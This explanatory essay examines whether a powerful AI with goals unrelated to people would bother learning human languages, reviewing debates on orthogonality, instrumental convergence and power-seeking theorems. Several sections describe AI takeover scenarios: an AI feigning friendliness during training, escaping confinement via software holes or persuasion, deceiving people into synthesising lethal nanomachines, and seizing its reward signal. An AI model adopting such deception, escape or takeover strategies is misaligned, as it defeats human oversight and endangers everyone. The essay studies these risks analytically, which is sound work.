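# Whether a powerful AI would bother learning human languages if it could eliminate or bypass humans quickly

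## The question and the dispute it comes from

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often picture a future system that plans, invents and builds better than people do, and whose goals differ from theirs. People could obstruct it by switching it off, taking away its computers or building a rival. The system might talk to them and persuade them, work around them, or remove them. Talking requires a human language, but working around people or removing them may not. A human language here means any natural language, spoken or written, such as English or Kalamang, a small language of western New Guinea. Would a system powerful enough to work around people or remove them bother to learn one?

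In a 2013 online debate, a commenter illustrated the question with a robot that has to fetch a banana guarded by several people. If the robot can do very little, its best plan is to persuade the guards to hand over the banana, or to buy it if it has money. A cleverer robot works out a route that stays out of the guards' sight. A robot with a teleporter goes straight to the banana, and one with a plasma cannon shoots the guards first. The goal is the same in each case, but the robot stops talking to the guards once it has a quicker method. This robot already knows how to speak, so the example addresses only whether it would keep speaking. A robot that had to learn the guards' language from scratch would have one more reason to look for another method.

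### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Two people might take the same Hungarian class, one because she loves Hungarian poetry and the other because he wants to be able to order dinner during an upcoming week in Budapest. If the tourist hears that all the restaurants have picture menus, he can drop the class without losing anything he wanted, while the poetry reader would lose what she came for if she dropped it.

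For a machine whose final goal has nothing to do with people, a human language could matter only as a means to that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that such machines are possible and that talking to people might still be useful to them. His statement, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that reasoning from ends to means can serve any end, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. It also includes the claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means. One of the means Yudkowsky listed is persuading the programmers that the machine is friendly. Together, the two claims allow for a machine that speaks charmingly to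 people only as long as doing so helps it reach its goal.

### Four abilities, and two ways of doing without people

Arguments about dangerous AI often conflate four things, though a system can have some without the others. Knowing a human language means being able to understand and produce it. Predicting people requires a model of them, meaning whatever inside the system lets it forecast what they will do. Such a model need not contain words. For example, a traffic program forecasts rush hour from road sensors. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through language, honestly or not. Caring what people mean is having the goal of fulfilling the intention behind their instructions. A skilled con artist knows his victim's language, predicts what she will do and persuades her, without caring what she wants.

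Prediction and persuasion are the hardest pair to distinguish. In the 2013 debate, one commenter argued that anyone who can predict how a listener will respond to each piece of information can steer the listener by choosing which pieces to share, over years if necessary. Another replied that complete knowledge of physics doesn't let anyone walk through a wall. That objection is partly right, since someone with perfect foresight might find only that no sentence would work. But if some sentence would work, the forecaster can find it, provided they also know the language needed to say it.

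Eliminating people means killing them or ending their ability to act, whereas bypassing them means reaching a goal without their help or consent while they still exist. The robot with the plasma cannon eliminates the guards, and the one that slips past them bypasses them. This matters for language because bypassed people can still notice what a machine is doing, object, and try to stop it, so the machine may still have some use for understanding them.

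The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason why a machine with no ill will might go beyond bypassing people and kill them. People who had built one superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Taking people apart for materials would probably be easier than protecting everything against whatever they built next. The essay responds to the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars. If this reasoning holds, the machine would bypass people only for a time, and would have no use for understanding them after that. However, this is only a plausibility argument, and it depends on the relative difficulty of the machine's options, which nobody has measured. A machine that could easily keep people from building a rival would not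 have this motive for killing them.

### What Loosemore claimed and what Bensinger replied

The question about language grew out of an older dispute over whether a machine could be clever enough to threaten humanity and still get its makers' wishes badly wrong. The reassuring answer is that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that if it does understand, its makers need only tell it to be friendly. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, defended a similar view in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He argued that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart, that dumb machines endanger individual people but not humanity, and that worrying about smart machines distracts from the real danger.

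In a 2013 essay, Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, tried to refute the simple form of the argument and quoted Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, as an example of it. Loosemore protested that he had never made that argument. He wrote that he was attacking the scenarios themselves, because they describe an AI that can outwit the whole human race yet believes it can "make humans happy" by doing something every human is begging it not to do. He argued that a machine that dangerous would have to understand many subtle things, including the plans of people trying to unplug it, and asked why anyone expected it to pass all those tests but fail the first one, understanding what "make humans happy" means.

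Loosemore worked this out at length a year later in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title comes from a scenario in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical that popular accounts associate with pleasure. MIRI had published a variant in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore argued that a machine could not both be too intelligent for anyone to stop and think that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will.

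Loosemore traced the mistake to the kind of AI that the people he criticised had in mind, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as separate statements, each with a degree of truth, and writes its goals in the same form. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, a score for how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable each one is. Loosemore thought that these people had also, without noticing, given the machine a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no context or protest can make it reconsider a conclusion it has reached.

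But a superintelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes. Many of its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it must cut its searches short for lack of time and memory. If the programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from such an error, the scenario would go ahead only if the machine replied that it didn't care. Loosemore held that no coherent intelligence could know it was fallible and still act as if it were infallible. He predicted that a machine with this flaw would redesign itself to work like a human brain, where many weak constraints settle each decision together and no single goal statement can overrule the rest.

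An obvious objection is that Loosemore won the argument by definition, because he refused to call any machine that would make this mistake "superintelligent." He replied that the objection fails if there are substantive grounds for treating the two kinds of machine as different. He presumably meant the contradiction between known fallibility and assumed infallibility.

Bensinger replied by distinguishing what a machine knows from what it pursues. He agreed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out what people meant by an instruction, perhaps better than they could themselves. But it would act on its goals, which its programmers had to set earlier, when the system was still simple and they could not say exactly what they valued. Learning what they really wanted would not change those goals unless the goals already gave weight to their wishes. Telling the early system to become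 friendly once it is intelligent enough to understand friendliness would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to specify that instruction so that it picked out friendliness rather than something similar, without the superintelligence's help.

Loosemore recounts an earlier exchange that shows the gap more clearly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which its makers have trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might also classify a tiny molecular picture of a smiley as smiling, in which case a powerful enough AI would fill the galaxy with such pictures. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face. It surely could, but in Yudkowsky's example the network does the scoring, so what the rest of the machine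 knows about faces doesn't affect the score.

Loosemore's charge applies to the MIRI passage about jars, which describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence". If the designers had succeeded, the jars would be a failure of reasoning, and a strange one for a superintelligence. The charge does not apply to the smiley case, in which nobody succeeded in making the machine benevolent. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has good reason to recheck its plans, but no reason to change their goal unless it treats the stated goal as a rough estimate of something else, such as what its programmers want. Loosemore made roughly this point in the 2013 exchange, saying that checking with people was part of the goal in his scenario, so the machine would want to check. That would answer the difficulty, but somebody would still have to build the wish to check into the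 machine, and Bensinger's complaint was that nobody knew how.

### A machine that never learned to listen

Loosemore and Bensinger were both discussing a machine that understands what people say to it. Loosemore's machine has to hear the programmers' objection before it can reconsider, while Bensinger's knows what the instruction meant and carries on regardless. Both assume that a machine must understand human speech before it can be dangerous, but on another view it need not. A brilliant engineer may not understand Kalamang because she never needed to, and this doesn't show anything about what she can build. If a powerful AI could likewise do without every human language, its failure to understand "be friendly" would not be evidence of weakness.

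The scenarios of the time allowed for such a machine. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper that Loosemore criticized, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm assumed that a future AI's goals would take the form of a utility function, a formula that gives a value to each state of affairs. They treated the difficulty of specifying that formula as a central problem. A programmer who writes a bad formula for counting paperclips can get a disastrous paperclip maker even if no human or machine misreads an English sentence.

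*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device of this kind, the Outcome Pump, which makes some futures more likely than others by resetting time whenever events score badly on a user-defined function. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. When things go wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it, and that future scores very well. The Outcome Pump doesn't understand language, regret or what the user wanted, but it is as deadly as any genie that does. Its power is magical and simply assumed, so it never has to learn anything about the world. The example can therefore show that a machine could in principle be dangerous without understanding language, but not that anyone could build one.

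Lists of what an AI would supposedly do regardless of its goal differ in whether they include anything that clearly requires human language. Steve Omohundro, in a 2008 passage that Loosemore quotes, expected an advanced AI to resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources. None of these obviously requires talking to people. Yudkowsky's list includes persuading programmers, which requires a language they understand.

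Bensinger came close to dropping the premise in the discussion under his essay. He wrote that a general intelligence need not know much about humans, and that an alien as clever as a person would probably fail to pass for one. His opponent answered that an AI nobody could talk to would be of limited use and limited safety, since nobody could tell it to stop. He added that writers on Bensinger's side expected a dangerous AI to talk its way out of confinement, which takes language. The two expectations are compatible if they describe different times. An AI that needs someone to release it has a reason to learn language, but that reason may disappear once it is out. Whether learning language is worth the effort then depends on how long the AI needs people and what else it would gain from language.

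### What has changed since 2013

In 2013 nobody in this exchange could point to a system that understood ordinary instructions and acted on them across many kinds of task. Today's leading systems are language models, which developers first train to predict text, most of it written by people. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Training then penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, across enormous amounts of text, to reduce the average penalty.

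Grammar, facts and a sense of what an angry customer or a nervous witness is likely to say next all help a language model predict text, so it learns roughly how people behave along with the words. Developers train it to follow instructions only afterwards, often with people's ratings of its answers or a written set of principles. Many then train it further as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools.

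This reverses the order that Bensinger and the MIRI authors assumed, in which programmers write the goals first and the machine comes to understand people later. Bensinger gave several reasons to doubt that anyone could get a machine to grasp ordinary meaning early enough to be useful, and he turned out to be wrong about that. But his distinction between understanding an instruction and caring about it does not depend on the order, and whether machines that understand instructions also obey them is a separate question. Developers today also don't write a goal as a formula and install it. The notes to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Nate Soares of MIRI, describe AIs as "grown" rather than "crafted". Making a system this way makes it harder to say what final goals it has, or whether it has any.

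An AI built from a language model would already know human languages from its training, so the open question is whether it would keep using them. It might go on talking to people and reasoning in English. Or it might adopt a denser code for its own work and for messages to its copies, and stop talking to people when they no longer had anything it needed. Developers can also train systems in other ways, such as self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. A powerful system trained this way would start without knowing any human language, and it would need a reason to learn one.

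## The argument that learning a language would not be worth it

A robot that can teleport straight to a banana has no reason to talk to the people guarding it. The argument that a powerful AI would never bother with human language extends this thought to every goal that has nothing to do with people. It runs as follows:

1. A human language would only be a means for the machine, because nothing in its final goal requires it to speak or understand one.
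2. The uses of a human language run through people. A speaker can ask them for help, hire them, deceive them, threaten them or find out what they are planning.
3. A machine that can quickly eliminate or bypass people will soon get little from any of these uses.
4. Learning a language takes time and computing power, and might attract attention.
5. A machine that chooses its means well will not pay for one that returns less than it costs.
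6. So the machine will not bother to learn a human language.

The claim that a language is useful only for dealing with living people overlooks reading, since books still inform readers after their authors have died. The claim that this usefulness would soon end depends on how long the machine needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. Even if both claims are true, "quickly" is ambiguous. A machine might be able to kill everybody within an hour of deciding to, or it might need two years of secret preparation for an attack that lasts an hour. Both are quick in some sense, but in the second case the machine has two years in which talking to people might help it, and in which people might catch it because it couldn't understand what they said to each other.

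### Harm without attention

Some writers expect that a dangerous AI would hardly think about people at all, in which case it would have no use for their languages. One of them, on a forum for AI safety researchers, compared people to the Hawaii chaff flower. By this account, the plant went extinct because people built things near it without thinking about how to keep it alive, though nobody meant to destroy it. The writer guessed that more than 99% of the extinctions people cause happen this way. An AI might likewise kill people by filling the environment with waste heat from its computers, or by removing the oxygen because it makes metal rust. The writer mainly worried that this would make supervision fail, because someone searching the AI's thoughts for a plan to kill people would not find one.

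Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treated the same kind of harm as a problem of badly specified goals. He quoted a warning by Amodei and colleagues that a goal covering only one aspect of the environment may leave an agent indifferent to everything else, so that it causes major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. A robot crossing a room might kick a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise it for that. On a larger scale, Turner cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture.

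Turner pointed out that Minsky's machine might correctly predict people's disapproval and still carry on, because letting them use the resources would lower the probability of a proof. In the discussion of the chaff flower, one commenter distinguished an AI that knows its project will kill people and doesn't care from one that never works this out. Another doubted that a superhuman AI would fail to work it out, since it would be very good at tracking the consequences of its actions. Neither kind needs a human language, since even the AI that knows can learn that people die without oxygen by studying lungs.

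However, people, unlike flowers, try to notice what is going on and stop it. One critic in the same discussion argued that an AI that never thought about deceiving its operators would be much less likely to gain a lot of power, because they would be watching for that. Another added that the easiest plans often involve asking people for more information or resources, which could reveal what the AI was after. If the AI chose more laborious plans instead, something in it, or in the way it had learned, must have taken account of the risk that people would switch it off.

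The original writer replied that the AI would be so much more capable than people that it could ignore them. He imagined himself in a dispute over public policy with a few dozen much less able opponents. At best they would organise a small protest, while he would find the one or two officials who made the decision and persuade them. The example supports his point about the protesters, but it is an odd one for an AI with no interest in people, because his plan relies entirely on finding the right people and persuading them.

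In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant imagined a trading program that learned only to buy and sell, but did this so well that it acquired a very large share of the world's assets. It could do catastrophic damage without knowing any language. Another participant thought that the world would shut the stock markets rather than put up with this, and that anyone who wanted shares afterwards would have to sign for them on paper in person. Both predictions are guesses, but the second shows that the program has no way to foresee that people might abolish the market it depends on. It could learn to model people without language, for example from how prices move after official announcements, but a system that could read the announcements would have more information.

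### Persuasion in technical plans

*Superintelligence 8* lists the six abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, earning money and improving its own intelligence. He counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Some of the six can replace one another. For example, an AI confined to a laboratory computer could escape through a hole in the security software instead of talking its guards into releasing it. An AI that was very good at AI research could also build social skills for itself later, so it wouldn't have to learn a language before it had a use for one.

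In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI does use people's trust. Once it is far more intelligent, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it needs to. Then it acts openly, perhaps by first killing people to remove opposition. The pretence is hard to keep up without words if people expect the AI to answer questions. Bostrom also thought it conceivable that an AI could design molecular machines brilliantly but lack skills in other areas. He added, though, that such an AI might need a wide range of other abilities to interpret what its users wanted, deal with unexpected faults and get hold of materials.

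Another of Bostrom's examples reverses the order of the banana story, in which the robot talks only while it is weak. He imagined a nation so far ahead of its rivals that it could disarm them all at the press of a button without injuring anyone. A nation still further ahead might persuade most people in other countries to lay down their arms with an extremely well-designed propaganda campaign. In this example, persuasion becomes possible only at the highest level of ability. Persuasion also leaves power lines and factories standing, which would suit a machine that wanted to use them.

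The best-known technical plan also includes a conversation. It appears in MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a version of an essay that Yudkowsky (2022) first published on the forum LessWrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) In the plan, the AI gets internet access and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. These form a tiny factory that builds machines the size of bacteria. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer, killing everybody within the same second.

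Nobody has built anything like these machines, and Yudkowsky offered the plan as a minimum that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could manage, expecting that a real one would do better. In the plan, the killing takes a second, but the AI needs people's help first. Somebody has to accept an order, ship a parcel and stir a beaker, and the AI has to write emails that don't make them suspicious. A robot arm in an automated laboratory could replace the person who stirs the beaker, which would shorten the AI's exchanges with people or make them unnecessary.

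MIRI also treats the manipulation of people as a danger in its own right. Yudkowsky's list of systems that would be deadly if their goals were wrong includes one "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has a two-way channel to people. He compared such manipulation to showing an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century, who could study the design and still not see why cold air came out, because it relies on physics unknown at the time. People understand their own minds poorly, so a superintelligence might find ways to influence them that they wouldn't understand even while watching it happen. If he is right, language could be one of the easiest tools for a machine to use. But the analogy doesn't establish that enough such methods exist or that a machine could find them without extensive trials on people.

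All these plans assume that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain but no great power over mice. An AI in the elephant's position would still have to deal with people, however clever it was.

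### Whether a week of learning would pay

A simple model, which doesn't come from any of the writers discussed here, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on the machine's circumstances. Let *s*₀ be the machine's chance of success if it acts at once without a human language, and *s*₁ its chance if it first spends *d* days learning one. Success is worth the same amount each day from when the machine achieves it until day *N*, and failure is worth nothing.

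Acting at once has an expected value of *s*₀*N*. Learning first leaves *N* − *d* days in which success can pay, so its expected value is *s*₁(*N* − *d*). Learning first is therefore better if

*s*₁(*N* − *d*) > *s*₀*N*.

Suppose that *N* is a billion years and *d* is 7 days. Periods as long as *N* are not unusual in the literature, where the AI often stands to gain the matter and energy of a large part of the universe. A billion years is about 365 billion days, so a week's delay reduces the total by roughly 2 parts in 100 billion. Learning a language is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than that proportion. Even a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing without language would gain from learning one if this removed a tenth of that chance.

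Now suppose that the machine discounts the future at 1% a day, giving later benefits steadily less weight. A week's delay then multiplies the value of success by e^(−0.07), or about 0.93, and the condition becomes *s*₁e^(−0.07) > *s*₀ (with *N* so large that its end makes no difference). If *s*₀ is above 0.93, no value of *s*₁ is high enough, because a probability can't exceed 1. This discounting is very steep, halving the value of a benefit in about 69 days and leaving less than 3% of it after a year. At 1% a year instead, a machine with *s*₀ = 0.95 would need *s*₁ to be only about 0.9502.

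Waiting may also be dangerous. If there is a 2% risk that somebody stops the machine during a week of learning, that week multiplies its chance of success by 0.98. If success counts only during the next 30 days, the week uses up nearly a quarter of the time available. The table shows how high the chance of success with language must be for a week of learning to be worthwhile.

| Circumstances | If *s*₀ = 0.5 | If *s*₀ = 0.95 |
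|---|---|---|
| Patient machine, no danger in waiting | just over 0.5 | just over 0.95 |
| Discounting at 1% a day | above about 0.54 | impossible |
| Patient machine, 2% risk that somebody stops it | above about 0.51 | above about 0.97 |
| Success counts only within 30 days | above about 0.65 | impossible |

A 2% risk is not an extreme assumption. MIRI's rule of thumb is that five other groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. If each of the five gained that ability on a random day during those two years, the chance that at least one would gain it in any given week would be just under 5%. A rival might not stop the machine, but it would give the machine a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky described the decision to attack as a similar comparison. His AI has a clear option to destroy humanity, and takes it when it thinks another month of growing in ability is too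 unlikely to teach it anything that would change its plan.

The model treats learning and acting as alternatives, which favours not learning. A machine that can copy itself could set one copy to study a language while the others carried on with the plan. That would bring *d* close to zero, and the only drawbacks would be the computing used and any extra risk of discovery. The risk might be small if the copy studied stored text, and larger if it had to practise on people. A single machine could also learn while it waited for its factories to grow. Knowing a language doesn't oblige the machine to speak it, so apart from these drawbacks *s*₁ should not be lower than *s*₀. A system made from a language model would already know human languages.

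So a machine's ability to eliminate people quickly is not enough to show that it would not learn their languages. The argument also requires that the machine is impatient, almost certain to succeed without language, or in danger if it waits. Impatience and danger are much weaker reasons not to learn if a copy can learn in parallel. Near-certainty is still a strong reason, because even easy learning can't add much to a chance of success that is already almost 1. But the machine would have to be right about that chance, and it might have trouble estimating it if it couldn't understand what its opponents said.

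### How the answer varies with the machine's goal

The claim that language is only a means is most plausible for a machine with a goal like making paperclips or proving theorems. If such a goal has no end date, the machine is also likely to be patient, because a week makes almost no difference to the number of paperclips it can make over a billion years. The kind of machine that cares least about people therefore has the least reason to avoid spending a week learning to talk to them. It would have no reason to keep talking once people could neither help nor hinder it.

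Goals that concern people are more complicated. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described how training might produce a system that cares about approval. Suppose a human judge, who is sometimes wrong, rates an AI's answers. The developers hope the AI will learn to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully. But a system that gives the answers the judge will think are correct scores as well as an honest one when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. To predict which answers those are, the AI has to understand both the judge and the judge's language.

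It is less clear what the AI would want afterwards. Karnofsky suggested that it might aim for "digital representations of human approval", the signals that a computer records when somebody gives a good rating. An AI that wanted only the signals would do better to take over the computer than to keep earning good ratings. MIRI describes the extreme version, in which the AI kills everyone before they know there is a conflict and then controls its own reward button forever. If the AI wanted people's actual approval, it would have to keep some people alive. That still wouldn't guarantee conversation, because a machine might produce approval with drugs, as in the dopamine drip scenario.

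Whether a machine with a goal of obedience would need language depends on the goal's exact wording. If the goal is to carry out as many human orders as possible, the machine needs people to give orders and must understand their language, although it might prefer people who gave a great many easy orders. If the goal is to leave no order unfulfilled, it could achieve this by eliminating everyone who might give one. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to harm people could kill them silently, but if the goal were to make them suffer, it would have to let them live. It could cause physical pain without words, but it would usually need them to humiliate people or make false promises.

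Learning a language takes up a larger share of the available time when a goal is short-term, as the 30-day deadline in the table shows, but a short deadline also weakens the reason to eliminate people. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday can't spend two years building a secret factory, and killing everyone before then, even if it could, might stop the deliveries of wire. If it already spoke English, its best plan would probably be to order more wire. A short deadline therefore supports the argument only for a machine that can get what it wants very quickly without people.

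An easily satisfied machine would often have no reason to learn a language or to get rid of anyone. Suppose its goal is to have a thousand paperclips, and it accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of producing them. If it has a plan with a 95% chance that doesn't require language, it can stop looking. But a small goal isn't enough to make a machine easily satisfied. If a machine tries to make the probability of having a thousand paperclips as high as possible, it can always count them again, guard them better or remove somebody who might steal one. Learning a language could be worthwhile for that machine even if it raised the probability only very slightly.

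### Do most goals lead a machine to seek power?

Few people would want an AI with any of these goals to eliminate humanity, and probably nobody would ask it to. The reason for expecting it anyway is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals call for the same means, including power. Karnofsky summed this up by saying that almost any aim is easier to achieve for somebody who controls the whole world, though he added that this is not literally true. When he wrote of AIs defeating humanity, he meant that they would decide what happens in the world, which might involve killing people or only "containing" them so they could not interfere.

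Turner gave the claim a mathematical form. His agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. If γ is close to 1, the agent gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. The power of a state *s* is then

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, and *V*\* is the total discounted reward that the best policy can collect starting from that state. The E means an average over the rewards that the states might have, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is the average ability to collect future rewards when nobody knows in advance what will be rewarding.

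Suppose each state carries a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets an average reward of 1/2 per step, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can choose at every step between two other states can settle in the better one, which gives an average of 2/3. The theorem also applies when some rewards are likelier than others. If one state offers all the options of another and more, at least as many ways of swapping the rewards between states favour the first state as favour the second. Since shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one option, Turner concluded that most reward functions encourage an agent to avoid it.

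Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that neither this theorem nor the usual informal arguments establishes the danger. He separated three claims about instrumental convergence that are often conflated. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An AI with several goals might similarly find power useful but still refuse to cause a catastrophe to get it.

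Thorstad made three objections to the theorem. The first is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent might want to stay switched on to save whales, for example. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad found little argument for this conjecture.

The second objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around and count sheep, for example, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the outside world, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. This might work, in which case the danger has an easy solution. But a sophisticated agent might instead recognise that counting sheep in a thousand slightly different ways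 is no better than being off. In that case, counting states is also a poor way to predict how it will respond to shutdown.

The third objection is about swapping rewards. Thorstad puts a small positive value on helping an old lady across the road and a large negative value on robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was ever close to becoming one. Adding to the list of crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, counting the possible reward functions that favour resisting shutdown doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

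Thorstad also questioned whether training would produce such extreme goals. He accepted that agents sometimes learn the wrong thing, as in one experiment where an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he noted that many of these examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

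Turner and Karnofsky had partly answered these points in earlier work. Turner, like Bensinger, distinguished knowing what people want from acting on it. The same distinction applies to GPT-4o's answer, which is good evidence that the model knows what people would think of the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with the power to carry it out. Cold Takes weakens that evidence further by arguing that an AI with almost any ambitious aim could see that giving acceptable answers during training was its best move.

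Karnofsky replied to the bank robbery example that people have scruples, which would be difficult to train reliably into an AI. Training can punish only the attempts to gain power that people notice. He also expected companies to keep pushing their systems towards more open-ended and ambitious tasks, which would make modest aims less likely. But he granted that an AI's unintended aims might not lead it to seek ever more control, and he found this part of his case less convincing than the rest.

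Turner only partly answers the objection about swapped rewards. He extended his results beyond perfectly rational agents to a wide range of ways of making decisions, and showed that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. This makes the tendency harder to dismiss as a quirk of one idealised model. But the proportion of possible settings that lead to power-seeking isn't the probability that training will produce one of them, so Thorstad's objection stands. It counts against predicting catastrophe merely because a machine has goals, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is safe.

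If Thorstad is right that capable systems will tend to have several goals and some understanding of morality, many of them will value something about people, such as their welfare or their instructions. Those systems would have reasons to learn language other than getting past people, so the first premise of the argument would be false or badly incomplete. Even a system that wants only to keep its options open would have a reason to hesitate before disempowering humans. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Learning a language would not limit the system's options in this way, because it could still choose not to communicate.

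## Reasons a capable machine would still learn: knowledge and trade

A machine that cares nothing for people might still learn their languages to read what they have written or to trade with them for their work. Their writing could still be useful after humanity was gone, but trade would require living people.

### Using what people already know

David Jilk argued in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017) that AI could not run out of control without something very like the human ability to use concepts and language. He was writing about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI builds a more intelligent successor, which then builds a still more intelligent one. He compared this to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, which has to sustain itself and get far enough before its own energy blows the material apart. An intelligence explosion would also have to sustain itself, since people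 could end it by withholding any help it needed. Each system in the series would have to stop people, or earlier systems, from interrupting its work.

Jilk thought that both tasks called for a "conceptual-linguistic faculty", which joins words, which are distinct symbols, to what he called semantic contents, the overlapping impressions left by experience. The sight of a bank brings the word "bank" to mind, and the word can bring back a marble lobby or a stack of dollar bills when there is no bank in sight. People use these links to imagine the results of an action, but they can also handle words almost as bare symbols, as they do in logic. A machine would not have to copy the brain to do the same, but Jilk ruled out programs like Cyc, a large store of common-sense facts in logical form, because they connect words only to other words.

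His argument about self-improvement starts with the premise that, outside their heads, people keep their knowledge mainly in words, diagrams and manufactured objects. Nobody can use the words and diagrams without the concepts behind them. Objects are not much easier, because an object's shape rarely settles what it is for. A machine that found a sextant would need somebody to demonstrate it, or a manual to read. It could take the sextant apart, but without the designer's ideas it would have trouble working out why the parts were there.

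Jilk thought that an attempt to translate all this knowledge into a form a machine could use without words would fail, and he used the speed of light to explain why. Suppose a machine had every equation of known physics, with a thorough explanation. The speed of light appears in many of the equations, so the machine would have to find out what light is. Its makers could show it the sun, lightning, fire and reflections, but it would have to work out what these have in common before it could recognise anything else as light. It would also have to recognise the instruments used to produce light and measure its speed, pick out their parts, and simulate how they work. If it turned to the rest of the literature, it would have to tell precise texts from loose ones, and physics from poetry. If its makers instead entered the figure of 299,792,458 metres per second, it would need to know what a metre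 is.

Jilk concluded that a machine without a faculty for language would have to rediscover a large part of human knowledge before it could build a successor. Faster chips, for example, require quantum mechanics and long practical experience with materials. Humans took about 100,000 years to go from having the necessary mental abilities to being close to building AI. Jilk expected a machine to be faster, but it would still have to learn how objects move, make tools, refine minerals and eventually invent the transistor, mostly by trial and error and without knowing that it needed one. Its makers could let it practise in a simulated world, but the simulation would be simpler than the real world, and what the machine learned there would transfer badly.

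A machine that improved only its software could do without the minerals. Jilk answered that such a machine would have no effect on the outside world and could not get more computers than people had given it. With internet access it might spread to whatever computers it could reach and do devastating damage, but he thought it would get no further without people's help. That last claim is less secure, because some of the equipment on the internet controls factories and laboratories. Jilk could reply that a machine without human concepts wouldn't know what the equipment was for, but it might find out by experimenting.

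The other half of his argument is that a machine can keep people from stopping it only if it foresees what they might try, which depends on their motives, their tactics and their ideas about its weaknesses. Jilk doubted that it could do this from statistics about their past behaviour, because people deceive. His example was Enigma, the German cipher that the Allies broke in the Second World War. The Allies took care not to act as if they had broken it, so an observer who only tracked their movements could easily have concluded that the cipher was safe, while one who could read their internal memos would have learned that it had been broken.

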